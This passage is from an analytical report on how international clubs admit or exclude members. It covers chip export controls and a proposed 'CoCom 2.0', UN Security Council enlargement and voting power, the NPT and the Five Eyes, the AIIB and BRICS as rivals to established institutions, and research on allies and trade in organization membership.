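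A likely reason that members trade more is that governments license sensitive exports more readily to a country that will not pass them on. If so, the regimes provide a club good as well as withholding goods from others, which would explain why states with little to export have sought to join. The evidence that membership causes the increase in trade is weaker, because several countries joined at about the time they entered the EU, which also increased their trade, and members tended to be friendly states already. The data end in 2010, before the large controls on chips.

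*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study of those controls, comes closer to the worked example. It matches American measures covering all exports to China of particular products in the chip supply chain with monthly exports of the same products from other producing countries. American chip exports fell, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose. Some of the increase may have come from Chinese firms buying ahead of expected Dutch and Japanese restrictions, in which case that part would fade once the restrictions took effect.

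The cost to members grows with the control list. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024. It also found that American controls on Russia in 2014 made firms less likely to export the targeted goods there. Neither result shows how many refused buyers found another seller, which determines whether the controls were worth the lost sales.

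### A new club for chips

Few countries can supply the machinery for making advanced chips, so a small cartel could cover nearly all of it. The Dutch company ASML, for example, dominates the market for advanced lithography. CSIS (2025) listed the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan as countries that control key chokepoints, and concluded that the United States could achieve only limited results alone.

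A July 2026 Just Security article proposes a "CoCom 2.0" made up of those five and the United States. It would start with chipmaking machines and might later cover the rest of the supply chain. Its membership is based largely on capability, unlike that of the first CoCom, although the five are also American security partners. Some of them already take part in Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on AI supply chains.

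Two bills in the US Congress would push allies in this direction. The STRIDE Act would require American diplomats to seek common controls. The MATCH Act would give allies a deadline to adopt restrictions like those of the United States, set at 150 days in the version described in Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). If they missed it, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their equipment. It can do this under a rule by which the United States claims authority over foreign products made with American technology, which gives Washington the power to act almost alone. Taiwan has agreed in a trade deal to write that rule into its own law.

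The Dutch government objects to both the method and the cost. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November 2026 that the Netherlands would not let others dictate its policies, and he lobbied to remove the MATCH Act from the annual American defence bill. Ministers from Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". ASML also faces pressure from China, which issued regulations in April 2026 that allow it to forbid companies there from obeying foreign rules it considers unjustified.

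CoCom also rested on an American threat, as supporters of the MATCH Act can point out, but in 1951 Western Europe depended on American aid and feared the country that the controls targeted. Lewis argues that Europe's main security problem now is Russia, not China, and that American threats to leave NATO have made allies less willing to help. SIPRI's researchers observe that proposals for a new regime have gained little support and that the old ones still function. They suggest that members might reconsider China's pending applications. Admitting China would bring in the largest supplier still outside three of the regimes, but it would also give a second rival of the United States the veto that Russia already has.

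The United States has meanwhile kept acting alone. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for many American-owned companies. The government judged these countries more likely to pass chips on, and said it might penalize states that tolerated evasion.

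Even a club that included every current supplier could fail if the refused buyer learned to make the goods. Just Security expects China to overtake Taiwan by 2027 as the largest producer of older types of chip, and Lewis thinks chips a decade behind the best are good enough for modern weapons. China is itself the outsider best placed to supply those older chips, and no choice of members can change that. The case for a new club is stronger for the most advanced machines, which China still has to buy or copy.

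Another approach would let buyers join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats the American chip controls of October 2022 as the start of a non-proliferation regime and proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let members buy AI chips under monitoring and forbid sales to non-members. This resembles the ozone treaty's trade ban, because states that stayed out would lose access to the goods. The draft is more cautious about chipmaking machines. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, but a factory can produce them for much longer, so a state could join, build an industry with other members' equipment and then withdraw.

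## The UN Security Council

The UN Security Council's sanctions and other binding decisions apply to all 193 members of the United Nations, whereas a state that Wassenaar's members turn away is free to ignore their control lists. Only 15 UN members vote on the Council's decisions. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have permanent seats, and any one of them can veto a resolution by voting against it. The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms.

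The Council's history suggests that doubts about a body's right to make rules are not enough to enlarge it. UN membership has nearly quadrupled since 1945 (Carnegie Endowment, 2023), but the Council has grown only once, from 11 seats to 15 in 1965. All four new seats went to elected members, and the five permanent members are still those of 1945.

### Why enlargement succeeded in 1965

Governments can change the number of seats only by amending the UN Charter. Under Article 108, two-thirds of all members, currently 129, must vote for an amendment in the General Assembly. Two-thirds must then ratify it, including all five permanent members. A permanent member cannot veto an amendment in the Assembly, but it can stop one by refusing to ratify.

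Decolonization had raised UN membership from 51 to 113 by 1963, and African and Asian states wanted more seats on the Security Council. That December, the General Assembly voted 97 to 11 to approve four more elected seats, calling the Council's composition "inequitable and unbalanced" in its resolution *Question of equitable representation on the Security Council*. China, whose seat the government in Taiwan then held, was the only permanent member in favour, according to the Heritage Foundation's *A Narrow Path to Reforming the U.N. Security Council*. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained.

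All five permanent members ratified within 21 months. According to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*, the Soviet Union was first, in February 1965, and the United States was last, on 31 August, the day the change took effect. African governments had kept up the pressure. In AfricanLII's *CM/Res. 11 (II)* (1964), the Organisation of African Unity urged its own members to ratify quickly and appealed to the permanent members to do the same. The United States and the Soviet Union were competing for the friendship of these new states, and neither wanted to be blamed for keeping them out.

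The Soviet Union had also lost its main excuse. It had long maintained that nobody should amend the Charter while Taiwan held China's seat, but the government in Beijing announced that it would not object.

The change also took very little voting power from the permanent members. In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik devised a way to measure such power. If members vote yes one at a time, in random order, until a resolution passes, a member's power is the share of all possible orders in which its vote is the deciding one. The five permanent members together cast the deciding vote in 98.7 per cent of orders with 11 members and seven votes needed, and in 98.1 per cent with 15 members and nine votes needed.

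India's ambassador, Harish Parvathaneni, has argued that the 1965 reform strengthened the permanent members because the ratio of permanent to elected members went from 5:6 to 5:10 (Daily Pioneer's *India says new UNSC permanent members without veto would be “second-class”* (2026)). On a measure of formal voting power, each elected member did lose a little, falling from 0.22 to 0.19 per cent. But the five permanent members together also lost some, and they now need four elected members to vote with them instead of two. The measure leaves out the influence that comes from money, armies and experience.

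### Three plans

The present campaign for reform dates from 1993 (Gupta 2020, in *The United Nations Security Council at 75*). Germany and Japan had become two of the UN's largest funders, and India and Brazil were the largest countries in their regions without permanent seats. These four now campaign together as the Group of Four. Italy leads an opposing group, Uniting for Consensus, whose members include Pakistan, South Korea, Mexico, Argentina and Turkey. The African Union has its own position, adopted in 2005.

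All three camps put draft amendments to the Assembly in 2005, and these remain the clearest statement of how they differ:

| Draft of 2005 | Council size | New permanent seats | New elected seats | Veto for new permanent members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of Four | 25 | 6 | 4 | Not before a review after 15 years |
| African Union | 26 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| Uniting for Consensus | 25 | 0 | 10 | No new permanent members |

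By Shapley and Shubik's measure, the Group of Four's draft would have left the five permanent members with 97.6 per cent of the voting power, since it required 14 votes out of 25 and added no immediate vetoes. Under the African draft, eleven states would have held vetoes, and the original five's share would have fallen to about 45 per cent. The number of seats therefore matters much less to the permanent members than the number of vetoes.

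In 1997 the General Assembly's president, Razali Ismail, proposed adding permanent members without vetoes, beginning with a vote that would have needed only two-thirds of the states present. His opponents secured a resolution in 1998 that required two-thirds of the whole membership at every stage. The Group of Four later needed African votes, and in July 2005 its foreign ministers reached a compromise with African ministers. An African Union summit rejected the compromise the next month, largely because it gave up the veto, and no draft came to a vote.

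### Where negotiations stand

Intergovernmental negotiations on reform began in 2009. Yokota's *Can majority support alone bring about Security Council reform?* (2026) divides the process into political support for a change, negotiation on a text, adoption by the General Assembly and ratification. The talks have never got as far as a text. On 28 July 2026 the Assembly carried them over to its next session after 17 rounds, and India complained that a few countries were holding reform hostage (Prokerala's *India decries UNSC reform held hostage by small group* (2026)). Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president until September, thought the talks had moved forward because several models were under discussion for the first time, but she conceded that agreement among the five permanent members was "not really realistic" (Louis's *UNGA President sees some progress towards UNSC reform* (2026)).

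Africa's bid for permanent seats gained support in the autumn, but states did not agree on a plan. African leaders repeated their demand for at least two permanent seats, and the Group of Four endorsed permanent African membership. In 2024, under President Joe Biden, the United States had backed two permanent African seats, but without vetoes (ABC News' *A (permanent) seat at the table of power* (2026)). Uniting for Consensus still opposes any new permanent seats and wants more elected members with longer terms (The Express Tribune's *Pakistan among 12 countries opposing new permanent UN Security Council seats* (2026)).

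China told the Assembly in October that it opposed negotiating on a single text or setting a deadline before governments agreed, and it praised the idea of seats that rotate within regions (Xinhua's *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026)). Russia favours adding African and Asian countries but no more Western ones, according to Sevriuk and Kostina's *Масса вето* (2026). That rules out Germany and probably Japan. In late October a Russian envoy said that no reform model had overwhelming majority support (RIA Novosti's *Согласованной модели реформы Совбеза ООН пока нет, заявили в ООН* (2026)).

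### What keeps the permanent seats closed

The usual explanation for the deadlock is that the permanent members can veto any enlargement that would dilute their power. The veto would probably be enough to stop the African plan. But no permanent member has had to refuse to ratify an enlargement of the Council since 1965, because the Assembly has not adopted another one. The veto also does not explain why the Assembly has not added more elected seats, which would weaken the five about as little as the last enlargement did.

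Rivalry among the other 188 states explains more. Italy would lose standing if Germany gained a permanent seat, Pakistan if India did, South Korea if Japan did, and Mexico and Argentina if Brazil did. Twelve opposing states cannot block an amendment alone, since that takes 65. But if Africa's 54 states also withheld their votes, the Group of Four could collect at most 127, two short of the 129 they need. The Group of Four and the African Union can also block a plan that adds only elected seats, and they have reason to, because it might settle the question for another generation. African governments are rivals too, and have not chosen which two countries would sit permanently.

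Negotiating by consensus lets these minorities avoid a vote they might lose, and Parvathaneni called this practice a disguised veto. The 1965 reform avoided the problem because it added only elected seats, which rotate, so no government had to accept a neighbour gaining a permanent seat.

Status also loses value when more states share it. A seat does bring rewards. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rose by 59 per cent while it was an elected member. Britain and France support permanent seats for the Group of Four and for Africa, although concern for status should make them resist most strongly, because their permanent seats give them more prominence than their economies would. Their support may carry no risk while reform looks unlikely, and adding seats is safer for them than merging theirs into a single European seat. China's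 and Russia's objections depend more on who the newcomers would be.

Defenders of a small Council also argue that it can act quickly and talk privately. Brookings describes how Washington and Moscow repeatedly used the Council to calm Cold War crises, including through direct talks at the UN. But the superpowers did much of that bargaining between themselves, which they could also do in a Council of 25. After its enlargement in 1965, the Council still helped end the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. A much larger Council might well draft resolutions more slowly, but size has little to do with the Council's worst failures, over Ukraine and Gaza, where one permanent member's veto was enough to block action.

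Partial roles can make exclusion easier to accept. The seats added in 1965 seem to have done this for a while, since the Assembly did not take up enlargement again until 1979 and postponed serious work on it until the 1990s. Elected terms have not satisfied the largest claimants. Japan has served 12, more than any other state, and still wants a permanent seat. India has hardened its position on the veto. The Group of Four's 2005 draft would have made new permanent members wait for a veto, but Parvathaneni said in October 2026 that all permanent members must have it for as long as it exists. Smaller states, which could never expect a permanent seat, have more reason to be content with a turn every few decades.

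The states seeking permanent seats have no good way to punish refusal. Germany and Japan each pay more into the UN's regular budget than Britain or France, but neither has made its contributions conditional on a seat. Co-optation, the exchange of privileges for support, helped to enlarge the G20, but the Council's permanent members already have these states' support. A dissatisfied state can found a rival bank, but not a second Council whose decisions bind everyone.

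### Viola's account of closure

The political scientist Lora Anne Viola argues in *The Closure of the International System* (2020) that international institutions mainly provide club goods, and that the members who control them want to keep that control. When pressure forces these members to admit more states, and more diverse ones, she argues, equal voting rules threaten their control, so they create new inequalities within the membership.

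Viola names three forms of multilateralism in her reply to critics in Newman, Debre and colleagues (2022), *Review of Viola, L.A. (2020) The closure of the international system*. Assimilative multilateralism makes newcomers conform before they enter, as the EU and NATO did in the east. Hierarchical multilateralism gives members unequal rights, such as vetoes or weighted votes. Exclusive multilateralism moves decisions into a smaller group. *In Larger Freedom*, the chapter on international organizations in Viola (2020), applies this to the UN's period of rapid growth, when poorer countries used their numbers to demand a new international economic order. The rich states did not accept the Assembly's majority as binding, and in 1975 six of them began the summits that became the G7.

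Viola's theory fits the Council only in part. The founders wrote the veto into the Charter in 1945, so it was not a response to later newcomers, and the enlargement of 1965 slightly reduced the permanent members' share of the voting power. But the United States began using its veto after the enlargement, in 1970. In the smaller Council it could usually find enough friendly members to deny a resolution the seven votes it needed. In the enlarged Council, the ten elected members could reach the required nine votes without any permanent member. Wider membership thus made the veto more useful to the United States, much as Viola would expect, though the new states' hostility to colonial rule also left it outvoted more often.

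The ozone treaty is harder for Viola to explain. Its founders admitted poorer countries and gave them a collective veto and half the seats on the fund's committee, because they needed those countries' cooperation. Viola claims only that inclusion "rarely" brings greater equality, so one case does not refute her. But it suggests that insiders restrict newcomers' rights when they don't need the newcomers, and that she needs to explain when that happens.

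Salvador Regilme doubts that Viola's theory, which is built on European history, explains the precolonial political orders of Asia, Africa or the Americas. Maria Debre asks what balance between inclusion and hierarchy would be best, and Viola answers that her book offers no standard for deciding.

### The nuclear-weapon states and the Five Eyes

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 limits the status of nuclear-weapon state to countries that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so, and every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Nearly all other states have joined on those terms, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

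The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five nuclear-weapon states. The other parties accepted this closed list in return for help with civil nuclear energy and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament. Many of them complain that the five have not kept that promise, but few demand to join the list. Enlarging it would defeat the treaty's purpose, because governments would learn that testing a bomb earns recognition. The Security Council has no comparable reason to deny India a permanent seat.

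The Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group, has a different reason to stay small. The United States and Britain signed its founding agreement in 1946, Canada joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand followed in 1956. No state has joined since. Suppose each member has a 2 per cent chance a year of a serious leak that exposes everyone's secrets. The chance of at least one leak a year is then about 10 per cent with five members and 18 per cent with ten. Each newcomer therefore makes membership worth less to the others, which is crowding in Buchanan's sense, unless it brings enough intelligence to make up for the risk. The five can also share selected material with countries such as Norway and Germany without admitting them. Because the group makes no rules for outsiders, few of them can argue that they deserve a vote.

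### Has exclusion cost the Council its authority?

Governments often question the Council's legitimacy. In September 2026 the Group of Four said its legitimacy and credibility were in question (allAfrica, *Brazil, Germany, 2 Others Back Permanent African Seat On UN Security Council*, 2026). But the group's members would gain from the reform they propose, and such statements alone do not show that states obey the Council less. The political scientist Ian Hurd argued in 2008 that advocates of a more representative Council had assumed, with little evidence, that new members would make it more legitimate.

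The best evidence of lost compliance comes from Africa. In 1992 the Council banned flights to and from Libya to make it hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The Organisation of African Unity decided in June 1998 that its members would stop enforcing the ban that September unless the United States and Britain accepted a trial in a neutral country. Both countries agreed in August, and the suspects arrived in the Netherlands the following April. The African governments objected to the sanctions and the proposed trial, not to the number of Council seats, and support for the ban was already weakening outside Africa.

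Representation mattered more directly in the dispute over Sudan. The Council referred the war in Darfur to the International Criminal Court in 2005, and the court ordered the arrest of President Omar al-Bashir in 2009. The African Union asked the Council to suspend the case. When the Council made no decision, the Union told its members not to cooperate with the arrest, and Bashir visited several African countries freely in the following years. An African permanent member might have forced a proper hearing of the request, which the three African states with elected seats could not do.

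These are exceptions, however, and deadlock among the permanent members has probably done the Council more harm. Democracy Without Borders reports that only about 5 per cent of draft resolutions fail and that the failures concern a few major disputes. That figure understates the problem, since governments often do not submit drafts they expect to be vetoed. Giving more members a veto might make deadlock worse. If the five were equally likely to block a draft, independently of one another, a 5 per cent failure rate would mean that each blocked about 1 per cent, and eleven such members would block about 11 per cent.

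Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto, and it has condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine when the Council could not. The Assembly can recommend action but cannot oblige members to impose sanctions. States that want mandatory sanctions still have to go to the Council, and governments campaign for years to win a two-year seat there.

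## The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and BRICS

In 2015 China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a rival to the World Bank that also lends for railways, power plants and water systems. Many of its 57 founding members are American allies. The AIIB is a leading example of contested multilateralism, in which dissatisfied states use or create other institutions to challenge an existing one.

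*Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) sets three conditions for the term in its title. An institution with established rules must already cover the subject, a dissatisfied coalition must move its efforts to another institution, and the two institutions' rules must conflict or differ significantly. Disputes within one organization do not count, so the General Assembly's resolutions on Ukraine were not contested multilateralism.

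The coalition can move to a forum that already exists, which Morse and Keohane call regime shifting. In the 1980s rich countries wanted stronger patent protection than they could get at the World Intellectual Property Organization, where each member has one vote and poorer members wanted weaker protection. The rich countries took the subject to the GATT talks that created the WTO. Developing countries accepted the resulting agreement in 1994 because they would have lost the tariff cuts in the same package if they had refused.

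In competitive regime creation, the coalition founds a new institution. It can choose like-minded members or write voting rules that favour it, but it also has to persuade others to join.

Dissatisfaction is not enough for either. If the coalition cannot change the institution from within and has no alternative outside it, nothing happens. If it has an alternative, Morse and Keohane expect the institution to adjust, since its members would rather concede than lose business. A challenge becomes likely when the members do not believe the coalition will turn to the alternative, or when someone with a veto blocks the adjustment. On this account, the most effective threats never produce a rival, so a list of actual rivals leaves out the institutions that opened up in time.

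### Five years for a vote in Congress

China faced an American veto at the IMF, but it had an alternative because it held nearly $4 trillion in foreign reserves. In 2014 it produced about 13 per cent of world output but had 4 per cent of the IMF's quotas, which determine how much each member pays in and most of its voting power. In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a reform that doubled total quotas and moved 6 per cent of them to fast-growing developing economies. According to the IMF's *Historic Quota and Governance Reforms Become Effective* (2016), part of the reform needed acceptance by three-fifths of the members with 85 per cent of the votes. The United States had nearly 17 per cent, so the reform had to wait for Congress to approve it.

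The US Congress approved the IMF's 2010 quota reform on 18 December 2015, and it took effect the following month. The reform raised China's quota share from 3.996 to 6.394 per cent, moving China from sixth-largest shareholder to third, according to the People's Bank of China's *The PBC Welcomes the Ratification by the U.S. Congress*. The World Bank had also agreed in 2010 to raise China's share of votes, but only to about 4.4 per cent.

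President Xi Jinping proposed the AIIB in October 2013, while the IMF reform was stalled. Twenty-one Asian governments signed a memorandum in Beijing a year later. The United States argued that the bank would not meet international standards on transparency, the environment and labour, and lobbied allies to stay away. Australia, South Korea and the EU countries stayed out at first, as *China, the EU and multilateralism* recounts.

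On 12 March 2015 the British government announced that it would apply to join the bank. The government's *UK announces plans to join Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2015) described Britain as the first major Western country to do so. An American official complained of Britain's "constant accommodation" of China. France, Germany and Italy followed within days, and Australia and South Korea applied before the 31 March deadline for founding members. Fifty governments signed the bank's charter that June, and the other seven founders signed by the end of the year.

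The United States and Japan were the only major donor countries to stay out. The bank admitted 13 more applicants in March 2017, including Canada. In January 2026 it had 111 approved members, some of which had not yet completed the formalities (AIIB, 2026).

### Why the allies joined

The United States argued that Western governments would have more influence over the bank's lending standards if they stayed out and pressed it jointly, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. That strategy depends on all of them staying out. Suppose ten governments would each gain 3 by joining, from contracts and Chinese goodwill. If all ten stay out, the bank has to adopt stricter standards to attract them, which is worth 4 to each. If one joins, the others lose that leverage and gain nothing by staying out. With these values, all ten will stay out. But if one government values joining at 5, it will join,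 and the other nine will then do better to join too.

Britain decided to join the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank although its Foreign Office had objected. The finance ministry wanted London to become the main Western centre for trading China's currency. *First Mover Advantage*, a study of the decision, also points to changing views of American and Chinese power, and to officials who could steer the question towards the parts of government that favoured joining.

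The deadline for joining as a founder added pressure because founders could help negotiate the charter. In 2015 European governments could join while the main rules were still open to negotiation, whereas Britain and Denmark had entered the European Community after the Six had settled the fisheries rule. The 600 extra votes that each founder received, as many as it would get by subscribing $60 million, mattered less. They nearly doubled the votes Luxembourg got for its $70 million subscription, but added only about 2 per cent to Britain's.

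Harm from exclusion explains less of the AIIB's growth. Countries that stayed outside lost nothing they already had, and could still lend through the World Bank and bid for many AIIB contracts. Canada waited two years and still got in, and neither Japan nor the United States has suffered an obvious loss from staying out. Knoerich and Urdinez's *Contesting Contested Multilateralism*, which uses interviews with officials, government statements and regressions to study why Western countries joined, finds that China actively sought them and let them influence the bank's design, because without them it would have been a small group of Asian borrowers. States that would lose by staying out do not normally need such courting. Rich shareholders also help a development bank to borrow cheaply, which matters because it borrows most of what it lends. The AIIB obtained the highest credit rating in 2017.

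This is almost co-optation in reverse, with the rising power granting influence in return for the established powers' support. China did not have to give up control, because the bank's most important decisions need three-quarters of the votes and China has more than a quarter. The Diplomat's *China led AIIB sees membership expansion* (2017) expected new members to erode that share, but Faude and Parizek (2020), in *Contested Multilateralism as Credible Signalling*, put it at 26.64 per cent when the bank had 102 approved members. At that share, even if China received none of the new votes, the total could grow by 6.6 per cent before China lost its veto. Most later entrants have been too small to use up much of that margin.

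Applications also spread between neighbours. Wang followed countries from 24 October 2014 to 31 March 2015 and found that a country was more likely to apply if its neighbours had already joined, if it belonged to other organizations led by China, if existing financial institutions under-represented it, or if it was less democratic. Baldwin's domino theory predicts a similar spread, but it depends on exporters losing sales, and an infrastructure bank does not raise anyone's tariffs. Governments more likely copied one another or learned from their neighbours that joining was safe. The under-representation result supports Morse and Keohane's emphasis on dissatisfaction, though it fits the Asian and Middle Eastern applicants better than Britain or France, which have more votes at the IMF than their economies would justify.

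### The two energy agencies

Rich oil importers founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after the first oil shock, to share emergency stocks. It admits only members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. By the 2000s Germany, Denmark and Spain thought the IEA was too attached to fossil fuels and large power stations to promote renewable energy properly. They led the founding of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) in Bonn in January 2009, despite resistance from the IEA's staff and the United States. Seventy-five states signed at the founding conference. Four years later Morse and Keohane counted well over 100 signatories, including the United States and all but two of the other IEA members.

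Germany, Denmark and Spain already belonged to the IEA and objected to its policies, not its membership. *Varieties of contested multilateralism* (Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl, 2016) separates challenges to an institution's policies from challenges to its political order, such as how it distributes votes. IRENA was mainly a challenge to policies, while the AIIB was largely a challenge to political order. Consistent with this, Morse and Keohane report that the IEA seemed to become more positive about renewables after IRENA appeared, as IRENA's founders had wanted.

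The IEA later became more open by creating association status in November 2015. China, Indonesia and Thailand took it up first, and India and Brazil followed in 2017. Association countries take part in much of the agency's work but have no vote. IRENA, which any UN member could join, had existed for almost seven years by then, so it is an unlikely trigger. A more direct reason was that the IEA's members accounted for less than 40 per cent of the world's energy use, and emergency planning for oil makes little sense without China and India, two of the largest importers. India asked for full membership in 2023, but the OECD requirement still made that difficult.

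### BRICS adds members

BRICS began as an investment bank's label for Brazil, Russia, India and China, whose leaders first met as a group in 2009. South Africa joined at the end of 2010, and the group then stayed at five members for 13 years. In 2014 it created a development bank and a $100 billion fund that members in financial trouble can draw on.

In August 2023 the five BRICS members invited Argentina, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to join in January 2024. Indonesia joined in January 2025. Saudi Arabia was slow to confirm its acceptance, but BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *Expanded BRICS Calls for Global Institutional Reform at New Delhi Summit* lists it among the 11 members. Since 2025 BRICS has also had partner countries, including Malaysia, Nigeria and Cuba. Before the New Delhi summit of September 2026, more than 30 states wanted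 some form of entry, according to The Rio Times' *BRICS Expansion* (2026).

Argentina asked to join BRICS under President Alberto Fernández, but Javier Milei, who took office in December 2023, declined the invitation before it took effect because he wanted closer ties with the United States and Israel. Argentina lost little by declining, since BRICS gives its members no tariff cuts or defence guarantees, and China went on buying Argentine soya and beef. Argentina also kept its membership of the AIIB. The benefits of joining BRICS are mostly political, and a new government with different politics can see them as drawbacks.

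Low obligations also explain why BRICS could admit Iran and the United Arab Emirates together. The group has no founding treaty and no common rules that a reluctant member could weaken. But its joint statements require consensus, which the new members have already made harder to reach. In April 2025 the foreign ministers failed to agree on a statement, reportedly because Egypt and Ethiopia objected to wording that favoured South Africa for a permanent seat on the Security Council.

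The BRICS development bank protects its founders' control more strictly. Its charter reserves at least 55 per cent of the votes for the five founders, however many other countries join. A country can join the bank without joining BRICS, as Colombia has done.

### Did the rivals open the old clubs?

A rival might make an existing institution more generous to outsiders or to members with too few votes. If so, the change should come after the rival appears and address its founders' complaints.

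| Established body | Rival | What changed | Did the rival cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | AIIB, proposed in 2013 | China's quota rose to 6.4 per cent in January 2016 | It did not set the terms, which date from 2010, but may have hastened approval |
| World Bank | AIIB | Members agreed in 2018 to raise China's shareholding from 4.7 to 6 per cent | Possibly |
| IEA | IRENA, founded in 2009 | More attention to renewables; association status in 2015 | Probably the first, probably not the second |
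| G20 | BRICS, enlarged from 2023 | African Union admitted in September 2023 | Unlikely, since the United States had backed its entry in December 2022 |

The IMF is the most cited case, because Congress approved the reform nine months after Britain announced that it would join the AIIB. Treasury Secretary Jack Lew had used the AIIB as an argument, telling Congress in March 2015 that emerging economies were looking elsewhere because the United States had stalled a modest reform. But the concessions Congress obtained had nothing to do with China. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* describes a condition that the Treasury seek to end the rule that had let the IMF make very large loans to Greece despite doubts about its debts. Members of Congress had complained about that rule since 2010. The AIIB may have shortened the delay, but no vote or document shows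 that it did.

Later events count against the claim. If the AIIB had frightened the IMF's leading members, they should have conceded more once it was operating. Instead, one quota review ended in 2020 without an increase. The next, in December 2023, raised every member's quota by half, which left their shares unchanged. The increase had still not taken effect in October 2026, when China's central bank governor urged the remaining countries to approve it and called for agreement on a new quota formula, as TMTPost's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议* reported.

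The AIIB competes with the World Bank more than with the IMF, so the World Bank is the fairer test of the AIIB's effect. World Bank members gave China more shares in 2018, but as part of a capital increase the bank needed anyway, and in return the United States secured higher borrowing costs for better-off clients such as China. Lipscy's argument about alternatives implies that the World Bank should adjust faster than the IMF. Yet China's resulting share of 6 per cent is slightly smaller than its quota share at the IMF, which has no rival of comparable weight.

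### Rivals that work together

Sceptics doubt that the AIIB was ever much of a rival. Its governance largely copies the World Bank's, except that its directors do not live at headquarters, and the World Bank has co-financed a large share of its projects. The two banks signed a cooperation agreement in 2017, renewed it in 2024, and updated it again on 15 October 2026, according to AIIB (2026). Political scientist Tamar Gutner, who wrote a book on the AIIB, describes it as a liberal organization that government officials and development-bank experts designed around existing norms (American University's *Tamar Gutner, The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2025)).

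Faude and Parizek fit this cooperation into the theory of contested multilateralism. They argue that founding a rival institution takes a lot of resources and may fail, so it shows how dissatisfied the founders are more believably than complaints, which take little effort. The signal restarts stalled bargaining, and practical needs then push the two institutions to coordinate. In China's case, they think the signal gave it more leverage within the World Bank. They also say that the AIIB caused few of the losses people feared, because China began accommodating the World Bank early to attract members. This weakens their claim that the signal restarts bargaining, because if the AIIB did the World Bank little harm, it is less clear why the World Bank's members should have felt pressed to concede anything.

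The AIIB competed to some extent with the World Bank. From 2017 to 2019, developing countries that had helped found the AIIB started about 22 per cent fewer World Bank infrastructure projects a year than they probably would have otherwise, including founders that had not yet borrowed from the AIIB. The gap had narrowed by 2019, and the pandemic makes later years hard to compare. The two banks also still differ in political control. In June 2023 the AIIB's communications director, the Canadian Bob Pickard, resigned and accused Communist Party members of running the bank from inside. The bank denied it, but Canada suspended its work with the AIIB.

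China's concessions suggest that an organizer cannot attract wide membership to a club while keeping full control of it. China had to accept familiar lending standards to attract European money to the bank, a precedent for the World AI Cooperation Organization that it proposed in 2025. The BRICS reserve fund relies even more directly on an established institution, because a member can draw only 30 per cent of its allowance unless it also has an IMF loan programme. The BRICS countries therefore still need influence over the IMF, which their fund was meant to supplement. In September 2026 their finance ministers and central bankers again called for emerging economies to have a stronger voice in it (Al-Monitor's *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions* (2026)).

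## Membership data and experiments

Britain, Germany and Australia joined the AIIB against the wishes of their main ally, the United States. This was unusual, because states more often share economic organizations with their allies. In *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023), the political scientist Christina Davis argues that this pattern arises because governments choose fellow members much as social clubs do, admitting friends and keeping out rivals, even when a rival could contribute more. In her account, geopolitical alignment, meaning shared security interests and foreign policy goals, matters most. Researchers usually measure it by formal alliances and by how similarly states vote in the UN General Assembly.

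### Allies and trading partners

In *The forces of attraction*, Davis and Pratt (2020) tested the argument on 231 organizations with economic aims between 1949 and 2014. Each observation combines one state, one organization and one year, such as Turkey, the OECD and 1961. They left out organizations that must accept every applicant, and states outside an organization's region, such as Sweden for the African Union. The state was a member in 37 per cent of the remaining 570,695 observations.

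They then estimated how the chance of membership changes with one factor when others, such as income, democracy and past conflicts, stay the same. On average, a state had alliances with 15 per cent of an organization's members. Raising that share by one standard deviation, to 42 per cent, raised the chance of membership from 35 to 41 per cent. An alliance with the organization's largest economy raised that chance by 12 percentage points. States with similar UN voting records were also more likely to belong to the same organizations.

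Trade with the members also predicted membership, and by one comparison more strongly than alliances did. The coefficients imply that a one-standard-deviation increase multiplies the odds of membership by about 1.7 for alliances and about 3.5 for trade. But one standard deviation of trade is a more than sixtyfold difference in volume, because some countries in the sample trade with almost nobody.

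Davis and Pratt also estimated what share of cases alliances and trade each explain. They wrote one formula with alliances but no trade and another with trade but no alliances, and calculated the probability that each formula had produced each observation. An observation with a 25 per cent probability of coming from the alliance formula counts as a quarter of a case for alliances. By this count, alliances accounted for 44 per cent of the observations and trade for 56 per cent. The share for alliances was 30 per cent among democracies and 51 per cent among other states, and still about 42 per cent after the Cold War.

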